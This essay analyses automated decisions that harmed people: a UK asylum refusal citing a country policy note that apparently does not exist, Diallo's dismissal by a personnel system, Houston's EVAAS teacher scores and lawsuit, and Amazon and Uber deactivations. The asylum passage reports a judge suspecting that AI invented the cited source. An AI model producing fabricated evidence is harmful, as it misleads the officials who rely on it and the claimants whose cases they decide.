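Nobody appears to have publicly traced a wrongful refusal or removal to the visa ratings, IPIC or either asylum tool. Tomlinson and Maxwell describe a man detained for four months after a raid over a suspected sham marriage, until the Home Office accepted that his relationship was genuine. They do not link his arrest to the marriage algorithm's rating.

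The closest asylum case concerns a Moroccan woman who had fled a forced child marriage with her own child. The Home Office refused her claim by citing a country policy note (CPIN) that does not exist, according to Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*. A first-level judge relied on the same note in rejecting her appeal. On a further appeal, another judge found that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". He thought the references had "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", as The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports. Her case was ongoing in late July 2026, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

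The judge suspected AI but did not establish whether anyone had used it, or which tool. The invented note could have come from the policy search tool or from a public chatbot that the caseworker used without permission. The Home Office requires caseworkers who use the policy search tool to open the full country note, so if that tool was responsible, the caseworker skipped this step. The first judge also had a chance to look for the note, so two people failed to catch the invented source.

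Norris said that the Home Office logs every question put to the tool and can audit them. If it also kept the answers, it could check what the caseworker in the Moroccan case asked and whether the tool produced the false reference.

Investigators tracing an omission in an interview summary would need the transcript, the exact summary the caseworker saw, the version of the model and its instructions, and the decision letter. They could start with appeals that claimants won because of something they had said in their interview, and check how often the summary had left it out. This would identify suspect cases but not prove the cause, because caseworkers also overlook evidence when they don't use software. A better test would be to have a second official decide a random sample of claims from the transcripts alone, without knowing the first result, and then compare how often the two decisions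 differed in cases with and without omissions.

For IPIC, the Home Office would have to keep the data and rule behind each recommendation, the official's response, and what later happened to the person. Officials must give written reasons only when they reject a recommendation, but a wrongful removal would begin with one they accepted. For the visa tool, an investigator would need each applicant's old rating and a new review of the application by someone who could not see that rating.

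Outsiders have little chance of doing this work themselves. In *Automated Discrimination*, a wider Open Rights Group report on AI in immigration, Chiusi (2026) found that officials routinely cite national security to withhold or redact information about such systems. The Home Office has also refused to publish the instructions that govern the summary tool.

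## A contractor and Houston's teachers: dismissals that managers could not explain

In March 2017 a company in Los Angeles locked a software developer, Ibrahim Diallo, out of its computers and then its building. His manager and director wanted him to stay and knew that his dismissal was a mistake, but they could not stop it. Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district scored its teachers with a private company's software and treated low scores as grounds for ending their contracts. District officials had the power to keep a teacher with a low score, but they could not tell whether the score was wrong because nobody in the district could check the calculation.

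### How Diallo lost his access

Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract. A much larger company had bought his employer just before he joined. It then laid off his first manager, who was to work from home as a contractor during the transition. The manager was supposed to renew Diallo's contract in the new owner's computer system but never did. Diallo guessed that the manager was too shocked and frustrated to do much work, according to iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* (2018). The system apparently held an end date well short of the three years. When that date arrived, the system began the termination without anyone having to confirm it, Diallo explained in ABC's *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018).

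The published accounts all rest on Diallo's word, mostly on a blog post he wrote in 2018. They begin with a 7 a.m. call from the recruiter who had found him the job. She had received an email about him and asked if he was all right. His manager knew of no problem. The next day his key card failed at the car park and at the office door, so a security guard let him in and his manager promised to order a new card. His account in JIRA, a program for tracking tasks, then showed as "Inactive". His manager could not reactivate it and asked the support team to try. The recruiter called again and told him she had received notice by email that the company had terminated him.

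On 10 March the guard could not print a temporary pass because Diallo's name came up in red, and his manager had to fetch him from the entrance. Diallo's director asked the support team for an explanation and learned that his employment had officially ended on 1 March. He had been coming to work for more than a week since then. The director ordered the team to restore his access and told him to come back. When he did, he was locked out of every system except his Linux machine. After lunch two security guards came to his desk with an emailed instruction to escort him from the building.

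### Why his managers could not stop it

In his post, quoted in the NZ Herald, Diallo explains that "each order completion triggers another order". Once the company disabled his key card, nobody could re-enable it. The system then automatically emailed security about the dismissal, and any later use of the card counted as a red flag. Diallo therefore looked like an intruder when he kept trying to get to his desk, as any employee with a faulty card would. Separate orders closed his Windows and JIRA accounts, and the whole process took several days.

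The director could tell the support team to restore an account, but this did not cancel later orders, and the guards had separate instructions. At first, she and her colleagues did not know who was sending the emails.

People carried out much of the dismissal. According to the ABC interview, staff received hundreds of emails asking them to disable different parts of Diallo's access. Each recipient saw one routine instruction about one account or door, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the company meant to dismiss him.

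Diallo gives two slightly different accounts of the escort. In the blog post, the director was furious but could do nothing. In the interview, his managers looked at the guards' emails "and they agreed". If the interview is closer to what happened, the managers may have complied with the emails sooner than they had to.

Over the next three weeks, Diallo was copied into emails as the case went to more and more senior people. The company finally solved the problem by letting the termination finish and rehiring him as a new employee, with new paperwork and a new key card. He lost three weeks' pay. His colleagues, apart from his manager, became distant, and he thought they did not believe his explanation. He soon left for another job.

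Darren Gardner, an Australian employment lawyer, told ABC that Diallo would have had grounds for an unfair-dismissal case in Australia. In Gardner's view, a company that relies on an automated process to fire someone has made the decision itself, so the managers' confusion would not have been a defence.

### Whether to blame AI

The AI Incident Database's *Employee Automatically Terminated by Computer Program* says that an "artificially intelligent personnel system" allegedly laid Diallo off. Nothing in his account suggests that the system was artificially intelligent. He describes one that sent a fixed series of orders after a date passed. The database also dates the incident to October 2014, more than two years too early, so its entry is weak evidence.

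Adrian Hopgood, writing in The Conversation, argues that the cause was a lack of AI. The software had no model of personnel rules and could not learn from data, and it acted on a human error. Hopgood suggests that a better system could combine the company's personnel handbook with lessons from past cases, and revise its conclusions as evidence came in. Such a system might have detected that a man whose contract had supposedly expired was still closing tasks, and that his manager had just ordered him a key card.

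Hopgood is right about the cause, but his remedy is more elaborate than the problem requires. An automatic message asking Diallo's new manager to confirm the end date would probably have prevented the dismissal without any AI. A cleverer program would still make some mistakes, so the company would need a way to stop the process once it had started. Diallo wanted a big red button marked "stop". One reader quoted by the NZ Herald added that the system should be able to undo the steps it has already taken, which matters here because the card was permanently disabled before the director got involved.

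The manager who forgot the renewal was less at fault than the people who designed a process in which one missing entry led to a dismissal that nobody could reverse. People often fail to fill in forms, especially after losing their jobs.

### How Houston's value-added scores worked

The Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, had more than 215,000 students in 283 schools when Courthouse News reported on the teachers' lawsuit. In 2011 it licensed the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, from the software company SAS. The district appraised teachers on instructional practice, professional expectations and student performance. It used EVAAS to measure student performance where there were enough standardised tests. Student performance made up half of the total from 2012 to 2014 and 30 per cent in 2014–15, according to the US District Court for the Southern District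 of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

A value-added score compares how pupils did with how they were expected to do, given their earlier results. Here is an invented class of 20 pupils, in four groups of five.

| Group | Predicted average | Actual average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| 2 | 61 | 62 | +1 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| 4 | 77 | 75 | −2 |
| Whole class | 65 | 63 | −2 |

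The teacher's value-added score is −2 because the class did two points worse than predicted. Group 4 lowers the score and group 2 raises it, even though group 4 has much higher marks.

EVAAS then divided the score by its standard error, an estimate of how far the score might be off by chance. If the standard error in the example is 0.9, the result is −2 ÷ 0.9 = −2.22. The district called this number the Teacher Gain Index and sorted it into five ratings. Anything from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average, −2 up to −1 was "below", and anything less than −2 was "well below". With a standard error of 1.1, the same score would give an index of −1.82 and a rating of "below".

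Chance alone would put some average teachers in the bottom group. If errors follow a bell curve and the standard errors are correct, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will score less than −2 in a given year. Low scores for three years in a row are much less likely to be bad luck, and one of the district's documents listed teachers with low three-year scores. But averaging over several years does not help a teacher whose scores are low for a systematic reason. Education Week (2017) reported the plaintiffs' claim that teachers of high-achieving students and of children learning English were at particular risk. A pupil who already gets nearly every question right, for instance, has little room to improve.

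### Why one correction can change everyone's score

The expected result depends on how other pupils did. In the simplest version, a class's score is its average growth minus the average growth of all classes. Suppose there are five classes, and class E's growth turns out to have been 7 points, not 12.

| Class | Recorded growth | Score | Corrected growth | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 8 | −1 |
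| B | 9 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | +1 |
| D | 11 | +1 | 11 | +2 |
| E | 12 | +2 | 7 | −2 |

The correction lowers the overall average from 10 to 9, so the other four scores each rise by a point. If class A's standard error is 0.9, its teacher's index rises from −2.22 to −1.11 and the rating changes from "well below" to "below", although class A's own results have not changed.

EVAAS compared Houston's teachers with a statewide average, so correcting one class would normally have a tiny effect on the rest. But the district calculated scores to two decimal places and the ratings had sharp boundaries, so even a tiny change could alter a teacher's rating. Jesse Rothstein, an expert for the teachers, pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 fall under different ratings even though the difference between them isn't meaningful.

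The district cited this interdependence as a reason not to correct mistakes. In a list of frequently asked questions, it told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay for the analysis again, and every other teacher's report might change. So even a teacher who found an error could not expect a prompt correction.

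### From a low score to the end of a contract

In 2012 the district made "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers, whom it identified by value-added scores of about −2 or worse. Principals' appraisals depended partly on whether the district met the goal.

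Over the three school years from 2011 to 2014, the Houston district lost 20.3, 24.4 and 25 per cent of the teachers it classed as ineffective. At least three-quarters stayed each year, so a low score did not automatically end a teacher's career.

The number of teachers who lost their jobs because of the scores is unclear. Zeph Capo, president of the Houston Federation of Teachers, reviewed district documents and identified 12 union members whose permanent contracts, he said, the district had terminated for low scores between 2012 and 2014. But all 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings. The district confirmed that four teachers had received letters saying the school board accepted a recommendation to terminate them for lack of student progress or low value-added scores. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers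 whom it had proposed to remove for poor performance and a lack of student progress. The court did not find that any particular teacher's score was wrong.

The other parts of the appraisal could have served as a check on the software, since a principal who had watched a low-scoring teacher give excellent lessons had reason to doubt the score. But the plaintiffs alleged that the district told supervisors to bring their ratings of teaching practice into line with EVAAS. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the allegation was true, EVAAS influenced up to 80 per cent of a teacher's appraisal in 2014–15, 30 per cent directly and 50 per cent through the principal's rating.

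### The case for the scores

A value-added score takes account of where a teacher's pupils started, whereas the usual alternative, judging teachers by raw marks, is unfair to those whose pupils arrive far behind. According to Battelle for Kids' *Value Added Training Module*, prepared for Houston's teachers and based on SAS's product material, EVAAS also allows for missing data, errors in individual test scores, changes to the tests, and pupils and teachers who move between schools.

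The district thought it was worth finding out who its best and worst teachers were. *EVAAS Myth Busters*, a Battelle for Kids handout for the district, cites 1996 research by Sanders and Rivers. The research found that pupils who had very effective teachers for three years in a row improved their test performance by over 50 per cent compared with pupils who had ineffective teachers, and that lower-achieving pupils were the first to benefit. If this is right, keeping a bad teacher does real harm to children, and the employer has to consider them as well as the teacher.

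That argument supports trying to identify good teachers, but it doesn't show that a particular score identifies them. The district itself admitted that academics were vigorously debating the method. Still, Rothstein agreed under questioning that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between EVAAS scores and a teacher's effect on standardised test results. His concession hurt the teachers in court, though a measure can be right on average and still wrong about many individuals. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, the plaintiffs also complained that the tests did not match what they were supposed to teach, a problem that calculating the scores more accurately would not fix.

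### The 2017 ruling

The union and several teachers sued in May 2014. They asked for a court order against using EVAAS to end contracts, and did not seek damages. The district asked for summary judgment, which decides a claim without a trial if there is no real dispute about the important facts. On 4 May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith granted it on all claims but one.

The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, and the property at stake was a teacher's employment contract. Due process requires that teachers facing dismissal be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Texas law gave them a hearing, a representative and the chance to cross-examine witnesses, but the plaintiffs said these were little use if they could not check the score.

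Smith drew on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests showed traces of cocaine. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but their urine samples had been destroyed, and an appeals court held that they were entitled to test the samples for themselves. Smith thought the teachers were worse off in one way, because a second laboratory can retest a urine sample but nobody outside SAS could check an EVAAS score.

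SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and that a teacher could not reproduce a score. Rothstein tried and failed, although he had much more access to the underlying code than a teacher would get.

The district replied that teachers received an explanation of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, showing how much of each pupil's teaching they were responsible for. A teacher could use the list to notice a pupil she had never taught, but not to find a mistake in the other pupils' data or in the software. The district also argued that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that if the district could not give teachers a fair hearing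 without those secrets, it had to stop using the scores to fire people.

Finally, the district said the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would or could freely disregard it, given the board's policies. The exit figures suggest that principals had more freedom to disregard the score. But a principal can decide not to recommend a dismissal, while a hearing officer receives the case after someone has already relied on the score, and the officer has no way to test it.

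Smith used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data, not that the method measures good teaching. The teachers lost their separate claim that EVAAS was so unreliable that it bore no rational relation to the goal of having effective teachers. The legal test for that claim is very easy for a government to pass, and Smith held that it allows "blunt tools" that may produce only marginal results.

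One of the rulings he considered, from Tennessee, defended a similar SAS system on the ground that it used a 68 per cent confidence level, while a civil trial needs only 51 per cent certainty. The comparison is dubious because a confidence level describes how often chance would produce a misleading result, not the probability that a particular low-scoring teacher is ineffective. That probability also depends on how many teachers are ineffective.

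The teachers' two remaining arguments also failed. They said the system was unconstitutionally vague, but Smith found that they knew a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how EVAAS measured them. That made the system clear enough, even if it was unfair or prone to error. They also alleged that principals' ratings were aligned with EVAAS and that this denied them equal protection of the law. Smith could not see how this practice classified teachers into groups, and said the claim would fail anyway because EVAAS had passed the rationality test.

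### The settlement

The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher while the teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. It also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the national union's press release, mentions nothing for teachers who had already left.

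In the settlement, the district agreed not to terminate teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify. This was narrower than some reports suggested. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) says the district agreed to stop using EVAAS, but the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Capo argued that the settlement in practice ended value-added dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

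Texas was already moving away from the method because of a separate lawsuit. The day before Smith's ruling, Mitchell (2017) announced in *ATPE settles lawsuit over state's teacher evaluation system* that the state's education commissioner would drop a requirement that four teachers' associations had challenged under state law. Districts using the state's appraisal model had been required to choose from four measures of student growth, one of which was value-added data.

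Houston's teachers went back to court in 2023 over a new evaluation system introduced by Superintendent Mike Miles. They claimed, among other things, that the district had not made the criteria clear, and a judge temporarily halted the system, according to Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023).

### A stop button and an audit

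Diallo's company needed a way to cancel the termination and undo the completed steps. His managers would have learned nothing new from an audit. Houston's school board could already refuse to dismiss a teacher, so adding another way to stop dismissals would have helped little. The board needed evidence about whether the teacher's score was right.

Giving teachers the evidence to check their scores is much harder than adding a stop button. A teacher's expert would need the software and the test results of thousands of children, and SAS and the parents might both object. Even if the expert reproduced the score, this would show only that SAS had calculated it correctly. A simpler safeguard was for the principal to judge the teacher's lessons before seeing the score, which is why the alleged alignment policy matters so much.

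The teachers had a better legal claim than Diallo, who could not invoke due process against a private company. But Diallo could prove the mistake by pointing to his contract and his manager. A Houston teacher with a miscalculated score of −2.01 would have looked the same as one whose −2.01 was correct, and might well have believed the score herself.

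## Amazon's automated warnings and terminations

Amazon uses software to measure two groups of workers in the United States. Warehouse staff are employees, and a manager on the same floor can ask them why they stopped working. Flex drivers are contractors who deliver packages in their own cars and deal with Amazon mostly through an app and by email.

### Productivity rates and time off task

Warehouse workers scan items as they count, pick or pack them. Amazon uses the scans to calculate a rate, such as items per hour, and compares it with a target. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a New Jersey worker warned for scanning 164 items an hour when the target was about 175. Amazon also warned Gerald Bryson, who counted stock at its JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, for making 22 errors in a count of thousands of items. When he slowed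 down to count more carefully, Amazon faulted him for counting 295 items an hour instead of 478. It eventually fired him over a protest rather than his productivity.

The second measure, "time off task", adds up the gaps between scans. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), which the campaign group Foxglove put online, contains rules that JFK8 used in 2019. Under these rules, a gap counted once it lasted five minutes. The data showed when someone had stopped scanning but not why, so it did not distinguish a broken machine from a chat with a colleague.

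| Time off task | Result |
|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes in a day, for the first time in 12 months | First written warning |
| 60–119 minutes in a day, or 30–59 after a first warning | Final written warning |
| Two hours or more in a day, or 30 minutes after a final warning | Termination |

A worker could therefore lose the job over three half-hours in a year.

Each shift, managers used the tool to find the "top offender", the person with the most time off task, and asked for an explanation. They could deduct any time they considered justified, and needed approval from human resources before issuing a warning. Most employees with at least 90 days' service could appeal some decisions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of hourly workers. Formally, this was meaningful human review, because the manager could question the worker, check the equipment and decide that no action was needed.

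Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes a sample case in which the tool recorded 47 minutes, although the five gaps listed add up to 51. The manager deducted ten minutes in the toilet and five for an equipment fault, but not 15 for going to the wrong floor, ten for talking to a colleague, or 11 that the worker could not remember. That left between 32 and 36 minutes, enough for a written warning. There would have been no warning if the manager had also excused the trip to the wrong floor.

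The manager's judgement mattered, but workers had to justify the gaps, and any minutes they could not explain counted as time off task. Workers told Vice that they could not see their running totals. Someone who did not know that a gap was adding up had little reason to note its cause.

### About 300 dismissals in Baltimore

In 2019 the news site The Verge published documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, including a letter of 4 September 2018 from a lawyer for Amazon to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people there between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity or quality targets. About 300 full-time workers were fired. The warehouse had about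 2,500 full-time staff in 2019, according to extracts from The Verge in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, so Amazon was dismissing about 11 per cent of them a year for this reason.

Amazon's lawyer wrote that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees. It said supervisors could override the process, the least productive 5 per cent of workers received a training plan, and workers could appeal. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* adds that Amazon called its lawyer's statements an error and said it was trying to correct the record with the NLRB.

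Both of Amazon's accounts served its interests at the time. In 2018 the lawyer was answering a worker's complaint about his dismissal, and a dismissal that follows automatically from a uniform rule looks less like a personal grudge. In 2019 the company was answering the accusation that robots fired its staff. NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), a docket that fits the letter's place and dates, lists a charge of retaliation in Baltimore. The NLRB approved the charge's withdrawal on 13 September, nine days after the letter. If this was the same dispute, nobody tested the lawyer's description at a hearing.

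Both accounts could also be largely true, because software can issue a termination notice without a supervisor's input and still let the supervisor cancel it. How often supervisors did so therefore matters, but Amazon does not seem to have published a figure.

Local managers seem to have had some influence, since discipline rates differed among three warehouses. Amazon told a court how many "disciplines", meaning warnings, suspensions and firings, it had issued at each in the year to April 2020. JFK8 issued more than 13,000 to a workforce of about 5,300, or 2.5 per worker. A warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, issued about 3.6 per worker, and one in North Haven, Connecticut, issued about one. If all three applied the same rules, managers may account for much of the difference, though the work and staff turnover may have differed too.

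Amazon has also said that less than 1 per cent of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or low productivity. That could still be thousands of people. The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021) found that turnover among hourly workers was about 150 per cent a year before the pandemic. In a workforce of 500,000, that means about 750,000 departures a year, 1 per cent of which is 7,500, but it is unclear whether Amazon counted resignations as terminations. At JFK8 alone, Vice found 18 people whom Amazon had dismissed in under two months for exceeding two hours off task in one day.

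### Workers on leave recorded as absent

Managers who disagreed with a productivity warning usually accepted that the worker had stopped scanning. Amazon's attendance system made a simpler mistake by recording workers on approved leave as absent without permission. The Week's *Amazon concedes its paid and unpaid leave system is 'deficient'* cites a New York Times report that Amazon had fired workers across the country because of these errors.

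Dan Cavagnaro, who worked at JFK8, took leave in 2020 and suggested a June return date on a doctor's note. He could not reach anyone to arrange his return. The system recorded him as a no-show and sent him notices saying he had abandoned his job. Amazon fired him in July, although he had written in capitals in his last email that he wanted to stay. Amazon offered him the job back after The New York Times asked about him. The company acknowledged some inadvertent firings but would not say how many.

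Human resources staff intervened in some cases. Employees described a rush to save workers' jobs when the leave system jammed and sent out large numbers of these notices. The staff had the authority to stop a dismissal, but they had to find the mistaken notices among the rest before the dismissals took effect.

### Flex drivers' ratings and appeals

Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) describes how Amazon rated Flex drivers as Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. The ratings mostly depended on whether drivers arrived on time to collect their packages, delivered them within the expected time and followed customers' instructions. Drivers delivered about 95 per cent of packages without a problem, and Amazon's software searched the other 5 per cent for patterns. It then determined which drivers received more routes and which had their accounts deactivated.

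Drivers could also lose their accounts by failing a photo check. Amazon requires them to upload photographs of themselves so that several people cannot share one account. Tiran Bajgiran, a Harvard law student, cites drivers who blamed failed checks on a haircut, a shaved beard or poor lighting.

A deactivated driver received an email and had ten days to appeal, without pay in the meantime. People familiar with the process told Bloomberg that software had probably written the first few replies, even those signed with a name. When human managers got involved, they usually reviewed the case hastily because they had their own performance targets. A former call-centre employee said that dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled problems for millions of drivers. Amazon said that it investigated every appeal and that the complaints did not represent most drivers' experience.

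Stephen Normandin had delivered for Flex in Phoenix for almost four years and had excellent ratings. In August 2020, Amazon began assigning him deliveries before dawn at apartment complexes whose gates were still locked. The app told him to leave the packages at the main office, but it was closed. He called the customer, as instructed, and then driver support, which could not reach the customer either. Meanwhile, his deliveries were running late.

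Around the same time, Normandin could not open an Amazon locker where he was supposed to leave packages. He spent 30 minutes on the phone with driver support, which told him to take the packages back to the delivery station. His rating then fell sharply. He called again to explain that the locker was faulty, and he says support promised to correct the problem. It never did, and his rating took six weeks to recover.

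On 2 October he woke at 3 a.m. to look for work and could not log in. Amazon had emailed him that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level". He appealed and received the same reply twice, under different names. He then wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking exactly how the company had reached its decision. Amazon sent its final refusal on 28 October. It did not address the locked gates or the locker, and said only that it had already taken drivers' difficult days into account.

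This account comes from Normandin, and Amazon may have had other reasons for deactivating him. But a reviewer could have tested his explanation remotely. Driver support had dealt with both problems as they happened, so its call records could have shown whether he was telling the truth. The reviewer could also have checked whether other drivers had failed to open the same locker that week.

Neddra Lira, a driver in Texas, received an email on 1 October saying her standing was "great". Amazon deactivated her the next day, the same day it deactivated Normandin. Both drivers' appeals ended on 28 October, in emails signed with the same name. This may be a coincidence, or Amazon may have processed appeals in batches. Without the income, Lira stopped paying her mortgage and for a time lost her car.

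Amazon fixed errors that affected many drivers at once. An early version of the software allowed too little time to reach the delivery station, and the designers corrected it after ratings fell for drivers in general. One broken locker would hardly change the overall figures, so Amazon could find that kind of error only by looking at individual cases.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a review

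Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon had expected mistaken firings and bad headlines. They said it had decided that trusting the algorithms was cheaper than paying people to investigate mistakes, so long as it could easily replace the drivers. The managers were anonymous, and no internal calculation has become public. Other former employees said the engineers had worked hard to make the system fair and had tried to allow for traffic and locked buildings.

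A calculation shows how a company could reach such a decision. Suppose its software flags 100 drivers for deactivation, 20 of them by mistake. Reviewing a case costs $30 and always catches a mistake. Replacing a good driver costs the company $100. A driver who is wrongly deactivated loses $5,000, about what Lira earned from 60 four-hour routes after paying for petrol. All these figures are invented except Lira's earnings.

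| | No review | Review of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cost of reviewing | $0 | $3,000 |
| Company's cost of replacing good drivers | $2,000 | $0 |
| Good drivers' losses | $100,000 | $0 |

The company saves $1,000 by skipping the reviews, and the drivers lose $100,000. If it considers only its own costs, it will pay for reviews only when more than 30 per cent of the flags are wrong. If it also counts the drivers' losses, reviews are worthwhile once about 0.6 per cent are wrong. Reviewers miss some mistakes, but catching even half of them would save the drivers $50,000.

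The company and the driver would also disagree about how much evidence is enough to close an account. Suppose that keeping an unreliable driver costs the company $300 in refunds and repeat deliveries, and that *p* is the probability that a flagged driver is unreliable. Keeping the driver has an expected cost of $300 × *p*, and deactivation has an expected cost to the company of $100 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 25 per cent, so the company would rather deactivate above that threshold, even if the driver is probably reliable. If the driver's loss is included, a wrongful deactivation costs $5,100 instead of $100, and the threshold rises to about 94 per cent.

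The result depends heavily on how easily the company can find new workers. If replacing a good driver cost $200, the 20 mistakes would cost $4,000 and the reviews would pay for themselves. Flex had no shortage of applicants in 2021, when people in the United States downloaded the app more than 660,000 times in five months. Amazon could be less sure of finding replacements for its warehouse workers. Fortune (2022) describes an internal Amazon report which found that reducing turnover to 2019 levels would give the company three more years before it ran short of people to hire.

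Legal liability could also change the calculation. If one in ten wrongly deactivated drivers recovered their $5,000, the 20 mistakes would cost the company another $10,000. Flex drivers could take a dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court, for a $200 fee. Bloomberg found that drivers rarely did because they thought it was a waste of time and money.

### Changes and quota laws to 2026

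Early in the pandemic, Amazon paused dismissals for low productivity but did not announce this clearly at JFK8. In June 2021 Dave Clark, then head of its consumer business, announced that the company would average time off task over a longer period, which he did not specify. A month earlier, a Washington State regulator had linked the pace of work to injuries (Long, *Amazon relaxes a warehouse rule, also will no longer test for pot*). Clark wrote that Amazon measured time off task mainly to find equipment problems and only secondarily to identify underperforming employees. Under JFK8's 2019 rules, managers were to look for the top offender every shift.

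State laws have since given warehouse workers more information about their targets. A Connecticut law in force since July 2026 requires employers to describe in writing each quota and the penalty for missing it. According to Seyfarth's *Productivity Quotas For Warehouse Employees Under The Microscope* (2026), a worker who believes a quota is unlawful can demand 90 days of work-speed data. Employers may not punish anyone for missing a quota they failed to disclose, set quotas that interfere with toilet breaks, or base a quota solely on how workers rank against one another. These provisions could give a worker evidence to put to a manager, but as Seyfarth describes them, they do not require a person to make the decision to dismiss, which is a matter for more general laws.

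New York has a similar law, and its labour department opened an investigation at JFK8 in November 2026. In *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*, Irizarry Aponte quotes a worker whose supervisors had asked for 150 units an hour, while managers called 250 the "new normal" in messages to each other. The worker had received neither figure in writing. Amazon replied that it complies with the law and does not use "fixed quotas".

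Amazon workers can lose their jobs over targets that change. After labour inspectors examined nine Amazon centres in Poland, the company said it based targets on workers' past results, according to Krytyka Polityczna's *Wyniki kontroli PIP w Amazonie*. Two union representatives there said the targets had risen by almost a third over several years. Targets set this way can rise even if nobody works faster, because the average goes up when the slowest workers leave.

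Amazon gives workers a balance of unpaid time for emergencies and may dismiss them when it runs out. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters' *TEAMSTERS UNION FORCES AMAZON TO HONOR RIGHT TO STRIKE* (2026) announced a settlement in March under which Amazon will no longer deduct time from this balance for strikes. The NLRB had not yet approved the settlement.

Amazon's recent statements about warehouse monitoring are hard to reconcile with its earlier documents. Managers told a European Parliament delegation in autumn 2026 that the company does not monitor individual employees, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP*. The delegation visited Germany and Poland, where practice may differ from the United States, but workers in Poland receive weekly feedback on whether they have met their targets. For Flex, Amazon's 2021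 statement that it investigates every appeal seems to be the most recent public account of human review.

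## Uber's automatic driver deactivations

Like Amazon, the ride-hailing company Uber has said that people review its decisions to close drivers' accounts. When Uber argued this in court in Amsterdam, the judges asked for details and concluded in April 2023 that Uber had not shown that its reviewers played a real part in three of the four deactivations before them. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations that it said no person had reviewed. Uber disputes both conclusions and has appealed the fine.

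### Fraud signals, low ratings and face checks

Uber used software to detect signs that drivers were cheating. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it flagged drivers who seemed to take needless detours to inflate the fare, and drivers who accepted trips without meaning to complete them. A driver might accept a trip this way to collect a fee when the passenger cancels. The software applied dozens of rules like these, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a legal commentary on the Amsterdam case. A flag could temporarily block the driver's account. Uber says that its staff then decided whether to close the account permanently.

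Location data can show that a driver took a longer route, but not why. The road may have been closed, or the passenger may have asked to stop at a cash machine. Intentions are even harder to infer. A driver who accepts twelve trips and completes three may be cheating, or may have spent the evening outside a stadium where passengers could not find the car. A reviewer could often find out what happened by reading the messages between driver and passenger or by calling the driver. A reviewer who sees only the route and the flag has little evidence for deciding whether the driver cheated.

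The second trigger was passenger ratings. According to the Dutch regulator, low ratings led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

An average rating is unreliable when there are few ratings. Suppose a platform blocks drivers whose average falls below 4.6 out of 5. A new driver with 17 five-star ratings and three one-star ratings has an average of 4.4 and loses the account. A driver with 497 five-star ratings and three one-star ratings has an average of 4.98. The platform could wait for more ratings before acting, but that would not help if many passengers mark a driver down for the price, the traffic or a foreign accent.

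Checking the arithmetic would not help that driver either, because the passengers did give those ratings, just as most of ICE's database matches identified the right student. To be useful, a reviewer has to ask what the passengers were complaining about.

The third trigger was a face check. The app asks a driver or courier for a new photo, and software compares it with their profile photo. If the two do not seem to match, Uber may suspect that somebody else is using the account.

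### The 2021 rulings

The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, said it had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers claimed that Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud and immediately closed their accounts. *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*, a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray on the start of the litigation, reports this number of complaints. Nobody has established how many of the drivers were innocent. Uber told the BBC that it had deactivated accounts only after specialist staff reviewed them manually.

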